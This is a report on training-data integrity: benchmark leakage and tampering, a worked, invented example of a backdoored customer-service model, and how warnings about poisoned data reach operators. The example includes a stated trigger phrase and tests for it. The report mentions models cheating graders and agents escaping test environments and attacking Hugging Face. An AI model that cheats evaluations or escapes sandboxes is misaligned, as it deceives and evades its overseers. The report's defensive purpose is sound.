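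Models can also memorise the hidden rules of a grader. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that involves writing a harmony in the style of Bach. The model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task did not mention them. This example alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because many textbooks give the ranges of choir voices. Across 66 tasks, however, a language-model judge found apparent hidden rules in 34 of the model's lists, compared with six for the earlier Kimi K3. The paper also cites stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule and found that the newer model kept following the old rule.

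OpenAI automated a similar test for SWE-bench Verified, in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to elicit memorized details from another model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. OpenAI gave these results as its other reason for retiring the benchmark.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

A memory test detects leaked questions only if the model recites them. A *twin test* compares a model's scores on the published questions with its scores on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has learned the published questions, even from a paraphrase or translation, should do worse on the new ones.

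MaxxBench does this for coding by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the altered versions, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The scores may have dropped because the models had seen the original tasks, because their developers had trained them on very similar ones, or because the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model that finished training before the originals came out would help separate these explanations.

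Writing good twins by hand takes time. *VeRA* (2026) generates them automatically from competition maths problems, along with a program that computes each new answer. Experts checked 220 of the new problems and found no errors, which suggests the true error rate is below about 2%.

A publisher can also keep part of a test secret from the start. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI withholds some. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems in the three easier tiers and 42% of the withheld ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the withheld part of the hardest tier had only 20 problems, so the comparison could have missed a moderate leak.

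A test made of unsolved problems has no solutions to leak until someone solves them. Epoch AI has built such a test from 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can compare models on the problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

These checks on training data don't help if the model can look up the answer during the test. The Decoder reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied fixes from the projects' change histories. Organisers can limit this by cutting off internet access or by letting agents search only a copy of the web from a fixed date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, uses the second method.

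### Deliberate tampering

Someone who can edit a benchmark could change its results on purpose. Suppose they changed the answer key for 20 of 1,000 questions to match a favoured model's wrong answers. That model's score would rise by 2 percentage points, and the score of any model that had answered those questions correctly would fall by 2. If the key already contained 60 accidental errors, 20 more would not stand out. An attacker could also weaken a grading program so that it accepts a particular kind of bad work.

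There are very few documented cases of someone secretly changing a test set or a grader, and none of the audits described here reports an outsider doing so. This is only mildly reassuring, because the auditors were looking for accidents, and a wrong answer key looks the same whether someone planted it or mistyped it. Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, found no tampering with public datasets after its July 2026 break-in.

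Cheating by the models under test is better documented. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis which found that bugs in test environments sometimes let agents manipulate the result. *OWE-Bench* gave a score of zero to any run in which a model intentionally cheated and the cheating reached the graded work. This changed the scores of eight out of 2,912 runs and would not have altered the ranking. The count includes only cheating that was noticed.

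Hashes and signatures would not expose an answer key that was already wrong at publication. An auditor can check a grader directly by giving it work of known quality. *TeamBench* confirmed that each grader accepted a correct solution and, where possible, made small damaging changes to working code to test whether the grader detected them. It also set aside tasks on which every model got the same result. 57 tasks, or 63% of those on the leaderboard, met the standard.

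Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. If the trail also listed every change to the answer key, outsiders could recalculate the scores without the disputed questions and see which models had gained from them.

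## Writing threat information that downstream operators can use

Deleting poisoned records from a dataset doesn't help people who have already downloaded it, copied parts of it into their own datasets, or trained models on it. They need a written notice detailed enough that someone who has never looked inside the dataset can check a system and repair it.

### What a notice should contain

A notice should name the affected dataset versions and any models known to have been trained on them, so that operators can tell whether the problem concerns them. A list of the bad records, or of their hashes, lets operators clean their own copies of the data, and a description of the harm helps them judge how urgent the work is. Many operators have only a finished model, so they need to know what triggers the bad behaviour and how to test for it. The notice should also give a remedy, and an interim measure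 if the remedy will take weeks.

The notice below is invented, as are the dataset and the model in it.

| Field | Invented notice |
|---|---|
| Dataset | HarborQA, 120,000 customer-service conversations |
| Affected versions | 2.3 to 2.5, published between 4 March and 19 June 2026. Earlier versions are clean. |
| Records | 300 conversations from one contributor. The attached file lists their ID numbers and SHA-256 hashes. Compute each hash from the text of the conversation alone. |
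| Harm | A model trained on these records may approve refunds without asking for an order number. |
| Trigger | The phrase "per ledger note seven" anywhere in a customer's message |
| Affected models | Tern-8B-Support 1.1. The curator has not checked others. |
| Test | Send 200 ordinary refund requests with the phrase, then the same 200 without it. Tern 1.1 approved 183 with the phrase and none without. A model trained on version 2.2 approved none either way. |
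| What to do | Block the phrase now. Then switch to Tern 1.2, or remove the records and retrain from a copy of the model saved before it learned from them. |
| Still unknown | Who planted the records, and whether anyone has used the phrase |

A real notice would also need a date, a contact address and a digital signature, because a forged notice could persuade operators to delete good data or install a bad model.

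### Following the notice

Suppose an online shop runs its support chatbot on Tern-8B-Support. The shop's inventory lists the model without a version number, so an engineer compares the model file's hash with the hashes the developer publishes and finds that the shop is using version 1.1. The inventory also shows that the shop fine-tuned the model on its own dataset, which includes 40,000 conversations drawn at random from HarborQA 2.4.

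The hash of the shop's whole dataset is no help because the shop mixed HarborQA with other records. The hashes of individual conversations match 41 of the 300 in the notice. But a random third of HarborQA should contain about 100 poisoned records, so the engineer suspects the search missed some. The shop had replaced customers' names with placeholders, which changed the hash of every conversation that contained a name. A search by ID number finds 58 more, for a total of 99.

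If the shop had discarded the ID numbers, a near-duplicate search could still have found most of the altered records. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) recommends *similarity hashes* for this purpose. These codes change only slightly when a file changes slightly, and malware analysts already use them to recognise modified versions of known malware.

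Deleting the 99 records does not change the trained chatbot, so the engineer runs the test. The chatbot approves 176 of the 200 requests with the phrase and none without it, which confirms that the phrase triggers approval. If it had approved none in either case, the engineer could have concluded with 95% confidence that the phrase worked on fewer than 1.5% of such requests, but the curator could still have missed a second trigger.

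The shop now blocks messages that contain the phrase, even if someone changes the capitalization or adds spaces or invisible characters. The filter also has to cover emails, order notes and anything else the chatbot reads. This filter is only a stopgap, because Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models also respond to phrases related to the trigger. The engineer searches old conversations for the phrase to see whether anyone has already exploited it. This search is possible only because the phrase was published, but dishonest customers could also use it to get refunds. A curator who knows who the main operators are could reasonably warn them a few days before everyone else.

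After switching to Tern 1.2, the shop has to fine-tune it on the cleaned dataset and repeat the test before removing the filter. Fine-tuning it on the shop's old dataset, which contains 99 poisoned records, could put the backdoor back. Training the old model to refuse such refunds would be quicker but less certain to remove the backdoor, because a similar repair did not always do so in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

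### LAION-5B: from discovery to reissue

The best-documented case of a curator repairing a very large dataset after publication involved illegal images, not poison. In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of roughly 5.8 billion links to pictures. In December 2023, Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel found them using perceptual and exact hashes, classifiers and a search for pictures similar to known ones. By LAION's count, the report identified 1,008 such links.

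LAION withdrew the dataset at once and urged users to delete their copies or remove suspect links themselves. LAION (2023) pointed out in its first public notice that the dataset contained links, not images, but this did not help users who had already downloaded the images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. These users had no list of what to delete, and publishing the addresses would have helped other people find the images.

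LAION (2024) describes solving this problem by comparing hashes of the pictures and their addresses with about 16 million hashes from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and 3,114 from Thiel. LAION then removed the 2,236 matching links without having to open them. It already had the picture hashes because it had computed them in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning, an unrelated threat.

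Of the 2,236 links, the Canadian list of hashes matched 1,129, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap. At least 1,089 links, nearly half, therefore matched only Thiel's hashes. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on links to images that its partners knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. The total number of abuse images in the dataset could be higher, because exact hashes miss edited copies and pictures that nobody has reported.

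In August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. The first leaves out about 65 million of the original records, mostly because an automatic filter had given them a very high score for unsafe content and their captions contained suspicious keywords. The stricter version leaves out about 176 million. Holders of old copies can compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete every record missing from it, which saves them from downloading the dataset again. Only about one in 29,000 of the records missing from the first version is among the 2,236 links, so the comparison removes those links without revealing which ones they are.

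A curator could use the same method for poisoned records that are dangerous to publish, such as working instructions for a weapon. The method also discards some good data, about 1% in LAION's case.

LAION complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. Earlier warning would have let it withdraw the dataset sooner. Researchers don't always have anywhere to send such a warning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting security flaws.

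### Models already trained on LAION-5B

The comparison cleans datasets but does not change models already trained on them. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that Stability AI, which trained its Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of LAION-5B, said it had filtered the data before training and also filtered users' prompts and the resulting pictures. A prompt filter works only where the company runs the model, because people who download an open model can run it without the filter.

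ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but also wanted "tainted models" withdrawn. Runway ML removed one of them, an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, in August 2024. The model had remained easily available for eight months after the discovery, and its removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

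LAION's announcement of the reissue gave dataset holders a precise remedy, but it did not list affected models or describe a test for them. Such a test would be hard to design. Operators can check for a backdoor by trying its trigger, but an image generator's ability to produce abuse images doesn't show that its training data contained them, because it may be able to produce them by combining what it learned from legal pictures.

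### Documents that can carry a warning

Operators can act on a notice only if they know which datasets their models depend on. Several standard documents can help them find out, though most were designed for other purposes.

| Document | What it contains | Place for a known threat |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) | Written answers about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and maintenance | Questions about known errors and corrections |
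| Data statement (Bender and Friedman, 2018) | Who wrote or spoke the language in a dataset, in which dialect, and who labelled it | None specifically |
| Croissant (MLCommons, 2024) | A machine-readable list of a dataset's files, with addresses, hashes and the layout of the records | None specifically |
| AI bill of materials in SPDX or CycloneDX format | A machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system | Entries for vulnerabilities |
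| G7 minimum elements (2026) | Recommended contents of an AI bill of materials | A link to known vulnerabilities in the model or system |

A warning fits most naturally in a datasheet, but software can't easily search a datasheet's prose, and someone has to update it to include threats discovered after release. A data statement can help a reviewer recognise that an unusual record, such as one in a minority dialect, is valid. Croissant is more useful for matching data to a notice, since an operator's software can compare the hashes in both.

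A bill of materials covers the whole system. Software companies already use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. SPDX 3.0 can also record which datasets a model was trained on, so an operator could search for every model connected to HarborQA. Since developers often build one model on another, the NSA's 2025 guidance advises them to track training data through each model's lineage.

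The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its minimum elements for a bill of materials in May 2026, after a more general outline in June 2025. Ten of the elements describe datasets, including an identifier, a hash and the provenance. None is a version number, although the elements for models and systems each include one. The example hash covers the whole dataset file, so it would not have helped the shop, which had used only part of HarborQA. The elements are voluntary, and the working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and has to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

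### How complete these documents are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a program to generate bills of materials from the public pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The program scored each bill out of 100 according to how many fields it could fill. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had the basic fields that identify a model, but only 39% named a dataset, 17% listed technical limitations and 10% had an assessment of safety risks.

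An operator who received a notice about a dataset therefore could not tell from the bill, for about three in five models, whether the notice applied. The problem is worse when one model builds on another. If each of two models had an independent 39% chance of having its data listed, the data would be listed for both only 15% of the time.

The scores are an imperfect measure of what developers disclose. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 were more than placeholder text. On the other hand, the field for intended use was empty in every bill, although many model pages discuss intended uses, so the program probably missed some information that was there. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may have affected which fields appeared.

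Popular datasets tend to be documented more fully. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 72% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had no *dataset card*, the site's standard description page. Among datasets with a card, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded had every suggested section filled in, compared with 8% of those with no downloads.

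Even popular datasets rarely include the information users need after a threat is discovered. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. None listed corrections or explained what happened to older versions, and only 30 gave a contact for the owner. The research dates from 2023 or earlier and would not have counted corrections published elsewhere, but new users are most likely to look on the download page.

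### What MITRE ATLAS adds

Unlike a notice, which describes one incident, ATLAS describes attack methods that many incidents may share. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on its widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. In September 2025, ATLAS contained 66 techniques, 46 more specific sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025).

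MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* defines a technique that covers both new datasets and poisoned variants of existing ones. MITRE D3FEND's *Data* describes another route that an operator might overlook, in which an attacker changes the labels that an outside labelling service produces for a private dataset. If the HarborQA notice cited these entries, a reader could quickly identify the type of attack and check whether other datasets had the same weakness.

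ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. The lowest grade, *feasible*, means researchers have made the technique work, and the highest, *realized*, means attackers have used it. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists training data poisoning as realized and includes an AI bill of materials among the recommended defences. The grade is a good reason to take poisoning seriously, but it gives operators no information about any particular dataset.

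The entries also give little help with finding evidence of an attack. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, is supposed to link each technique to the files, logs or other traces it involves, but it lists none for either of these techniques. The numbering can also cause confusion, because D3FEND gives *Publish Poisoned Datasets* the number AML.T0019, while Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* uses AML.T0115 for poisoned datasets, models and tools that attackers publish. A notice should therefore include the technique's number and title and the ATLAS release.

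Databases of specific AI threats are still small. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities. The indicators they collected for malicious models were file hashes, repository names and network addresses. These can identify a file that carries malware, but not a set of plausible conversations that teach a model to approve refunds.

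### Why CVE numbers fit datasets poorly

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns numbers to software security flaws so that vendors, scanning tools and operators can all use the same identifier for the same flaw. A similar system could help with datasets, because copies often circulate under several names.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most problems with AI models should not get CVE numbers. Under the CVE programme's rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and publishes its own models, would handle poisoned datasets through provenance checks and other supply-chain security measures. It makes a possible exception for a model file with a planted backdoor, because operators can identify and replace that file.

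The same argument could apply to HarborQA 2.4, which also has a hash and a corrected replacement, but correcting a dataset does not change any model that has already learned from it. A software patch, by contrast, removes a flaw from every computer that installs it. Whether a model trained on HarborQA 2.4 has the backdoor depends on which records its developer used and how the training went. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, points out that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. If Tern approves 183 of 200 fraudulent refunds and another model trained on the same data approves three, someone has to decide whether the second model is vulnerable too.

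Matching a numbered flaw to the products it affects is difficult even for ordinary software. Participants at a July 2026 CVE Program forum blamed inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers for false alarms and extra manual work (CVE Program, 2026). Datasets would probably be harder to match, since people filter, merge and translate them, often without recording the original name.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that a working group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE numbers. Without waiting for that document, a curator can give a notice its own permanent identifier and list every name, version and hash under which the dataset has circulated. This would give operators most of what they need to search their inventories.

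## How threat information reaches operators, and who must provide it

No organisation is responsible for telling everyone who runs a model that its training data was poisoned. The United States has several voluntary channels that could carry such a warning. The European Union has set legal duties instead, but most do not apply yet.

### Who can use each channel

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has the clearest remit for data threats. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about their models' weaknesses, attacks on the models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives data poisoning as an example of a weakness members may report.

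The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It mentions poisoning only as something they may share, so it is unclear whether any member has reported a case. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside the group, starting with other frontier AI developers, and said it would set up channels to governments and others "as needed", which would make hospitals a low priority.

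The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a channel that is open to more organisations. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how organisations can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency may do with a report. According to CISA, the playbook is for companies that adopt AI as well as those that build it, so a hospital could use it. The agency's announcement doesn't mention data poisoning, but a poisoned dataset would fit the description of an AI vulnerability.

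The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC) for AI. An ISAC is a hub through which organisations exchange warnings, and sectors such as water, finance and healthcare already have one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the AI centre would be the first devoted to a technology instead of a sector, and that it could carry warnings about vulnerabilities in AI models. The centre did not exist as of the latest official update, in February 2026. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes CISA's Nick Andersen calling the plan a "pre-decisional memo" with no timeline.

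Some people in the field think the centre is unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing, and that the existing centres already discuss AI threats. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its argument is stronger for attacks that use AI than for attacks on AI. A bank's security team can recognise a phishing email whether or not AI wrote it, but few teams know how to test a model for a backdoor.

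Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026, is the newest channel. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), AI companies, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure use it to avoid duplicating work on software flaws and to get the flaws fixed. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The White House declined to name the participating companies. Officials fear that attackers could use such flaws to reach hospitals and other services, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

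Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI systems find in software. According to Mondaq, it collects reports of these flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and speeds up the delivery of patches. The loader bug that let a malicious dataset run code on Hugging Face's servers would have suited it, but a few hundred conversations that teach a model to approve refunds would not, because the software that reads them has no flaw to patch.

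| Channel | Who can take part | Does it cover poisoned data? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Yes, by name | Running since March 2025 |
| CISA playbook | AI developers, providers and adopters | Probably, as an AI vulnerability | Published January 2025, voluntary |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Probably | No launch date as of February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | AI companies and critical infrastructure operators | Only if a software flaw is involved | Launched July 2026, voluntary |

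Which part of the US government should be in charge is also unsettled. AI is not an official critical infrastructure sector, a status that would give it a lead agency and access to federal services. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to change that and put CISA in the lead. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was absent from public announcements about the White House's new AI task force on cybersecurity risks.

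### From a laboratory to a hospital

Suppose researchers at an AI company discover a backdoor in a public dataset of medical conversations. A hospital has bought an assistant that summarises patients' notes. The vendor built it on an open model that someone else had fine-tuned on that dataset. When a certain phrase appears in the notes, the summary leaves out the patient's drug allergies.

The AI company can warn the other members of the Forum immediately, but neither the vendor nor the hospital is a member. It can also report the backdoor to CISA, which could alert Health-ISAC, the health sector's hub. The hospital's security team might then receive a notice about a dataset it has never heard of, because it knows only the name of the product it bought and perhaps the name of the vendor's model. Only the vendor can link the dataset to the product, and only if it knows what data its supplier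 trained on. Most of the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated from public model pages did not name a dataset.

The warning can get lost at every handover. If four organisations in a row each independently pass it on 80% of the time, it reaches the hospital 41% of the time. A public notice shortens the chain, but somebody still has to read it and recognise that it applies.

The vendor is best placed to watch for threat notices and pass them on, since it knows its customers and can run the test in the notice on its own product. A hospital could therefore get more protection from a contract that obliges the vendor to do this than from joining another sharing group. Hospitals could also report problems to the vendor. If a doctor reports a missing allergy, the vendor can check whether other hospitals have seen the same problem.

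### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its data duties on *providers* of *high-risk* systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A hospital that uses such a system is a *deployer*.

| Article | What the provider must do | What it could mean for poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Use training, validation and test data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors | Check for both poisoned and corrupted records |
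| 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, security and known circumstances that could affect them | Describe a known backdoor |
| 15 | Take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning | Screen the data and have a plan for repairs |
| 20 | Correct a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers where applicable | Warn the hospital |
| 25 | Have a written agreement with suppliers of components about the information they will provide | Find out which datasets the supplier used |

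Article 15 is unusual in naming data poisoning, but it sets no detection rate and prescribes no method. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this delay as one reason for postponing all five duties, which the Act originally scheduled for August 2026 and August 2027. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes medical devices in the latter group, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use.

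The hospital's assistant might fall under either date or neither. If it helps decide who is treated first in an emergency, it is on the Annex III list. If it counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the 2028 date applies. If it only drafts summaries for a doctor to check, the vendor may be able to argue that it isn't high-risk, and then none of the five articles would protect the hospital.

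Systems already on the market are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that this test applies to each type and model, not each copy sold. A vendor that launched a diagnostic device in June 2028 and never changed its design could therefore still be selling it years later without meeting these requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may help some public hospitals. Existing EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to warn users when they correct a dangerous fault, but it was not written with training data in mind.

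The 2026 amendments strengthened one duty by allowing fines for companies that break the rule on supplier agreements in Article 25, once that article applies. However, the rule exempts anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The exemption would probably cover the curator of a free dataset, who is often the first person able to identify the bad records.

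The amendments did not delay the separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task and include the large language models behind most chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must describe where the data came from and how the provider selected it. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by 2 August 2025. According to Legal 500, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

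These duties would help the vendor find out what a model learned from, but they have gaps. Providers of free, open-source models need only the summary and a copyright policy, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of such powerful models must report serious incidents to the authorities. None of these rules requires a provider to warn hospitals when it learns that a dataset was poisoned.

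### Certifying that data is clean

The US has no comparable federal law on training data, only advice. The NSA guidance encourages buyers to ask suppliers to certify that they know of no compromise in their data. It sets a higher standard for curators, who should certify to the best of their ability that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

The same document says that filtering bad data out of web-scale collections is still a research problem. It calls the work a "best-effort endeavor" and says nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it. This makes it hard for curators to sign their certificate honestly. Even ImageNet, which people curated far more carefully than any web crawl, contains many wrong labels.

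The certificate about known compromises is easy to sign but goes out of date. In the invented HarborQA case, the curator could truthfully have certified each poisoned version on the day it came out, because nobody had found the 300 conversations yet. A buyer would also need the curator to promise a warning if anyone later finds a compromise.

The NSA guidance also proposes that suppliers describe their filtering and provide test results, which would be more useful than a certificate with only a signature. A supplier might plant 100 poisoned records of a stated kind in a copy of the dataset and report how many its filters caught. If they caught all 100, a buyer could be 95% confident that the detection rate for that kind of poison was at least 97%. The buyer would not learn how well the filters catch other kinds, but would know what the supplier had looked for and how often the filters found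 it.

The EU's binding approach and the US's voluntary one share a weakness. Both ask for reasonable effort without defining it, because methods for finding poisoned and faulty data are not yet reliable enough to base a definition on. A regulator could more easily require suppliers to publish their test results and warn customers about known problems, since both are easy to check.

### How widely to publish a threat

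The main argument for publishing a data threat is that nobody knows who needs the information. Anyone can download a public dataset, and LAION had no list of the people who held copies of LAION-5B. Private channels also tend to reach large AI companies first, even though those companies have the staff to find a backdoor themselves and a small hospital vendor does not.

The main argument against is that attackers read notices too. How much they gain depends on the detail:

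- A list of hashes or record numbers tells an attacker little, except that someone has discovered the records.
- The trigger lets any reader exploit every model that still has the backdoor.
- An account of how the attacker got past the filters could help with the next attack on a different dataset.

A curator can publish the hashes and affected versions immediately and give the trigger to known vendors before publishing it. The delay should be short, because the original attacker already has the trigger, and operators who hold only a finished model need the trigger to test it. Vendors could run the test for their customers so that fewer people need to see the trigger. The curator can withhold the account of how the attacker got in until curators have fixed their filters. The Forum plans to use only its own channel to share material it considers too sensitive to publish.

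Sending operators too many warnings can be as unhelpful as sending too few. Mondaq reports that Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August 2026 because AI systems were finding software flaws so quickly. If a hospital received 2,000 notices a year and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 667 hours. A program that compared the notices with the hospital's inventory and passed on only 40 possible matches would reduce that to about 13 hours. But the program could match a notice about a dataset only if the inventory named that dataset, and many inventories would not.

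### Legal risk for companies that share

A company that reports a backdoor in its own model gives customers and regulators grounds to act against the company. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report to the authorities. If telling a competitor about a suspected problem set a legal deadline for reporting it, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to say nothing until it was sure.

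AI companies have been slow to disclose other problems. CNA reports that after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of agents escaping their test environments. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out about the cases. In November the White House task force discussed national standards for reporting such incidents, and ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

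The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shares the abbreviation CISA with the US cybersecurity agency, already gives companies in the US some protection when they share threat information. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act shields companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits. The act also exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information requests.

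A trigger phrase or the hash of a poisoned file could plausibly count as a threat indicator, and a filter that blocks the phrase could count as a defensive measure. An accidental error, such as thousands of mislabelled X-rays, probably would not qualify, because there is no attacker. The law also does not excuse a company from liability for selling a faulty model.

The law was still in force on 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December. It has survived on a series of short extensions:

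| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The law lapsed when the federal government shut down |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second short lapse, it was renewed until 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it until 11 December |

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information sharing law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a long renewal over free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle would be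 at risk without the law.

The effect of another lapse is uncertain. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the autumn 2025 lapse had only a limited effect on sharing. That lapse lasted six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the law, so a permanent expiry could do more damage.

### Whether sharing has prevented harm

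No public evidence shows that a warning passed through any of these channels has stopped poisoned data from causing harm. The Forum says sharing has helped its members make their models safer, but it gives no examples or figures. Gold Eagle is less than five months old and mostly deals with something else.

The best-known success claimed for threat sharing involves ordinary hacking. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, credits the 2015 law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and shared information with 80 other countries. Brown works for a law firm that advises companies on such matters, and nobody knows how the response would have gone without the law. Network engineers could also find and expel the intruders, which is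 easier than removing a behaviour from a trained model.

The lack of evidence is unsurprising because there are few confirmed poisoning attacks, members share information confidentially, and prevented harms leave no record. The Forum could provide some evidence without revealing secrets by publishing how many poisoning reports its members exchanged each year and how many led someone to withdraw a dataset or retrain a model.

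Warnings sent directly to whoever can fix a problem have a better record. Carlini and colleagues warned dataset curators, Leon warned the services behind the leaked keys, and Bitdefender warned Hugging Face. All three warnings led to fixes. None of these cases involved a backdoor in a trained model, and in each case one organisation could make the fix for everyone.
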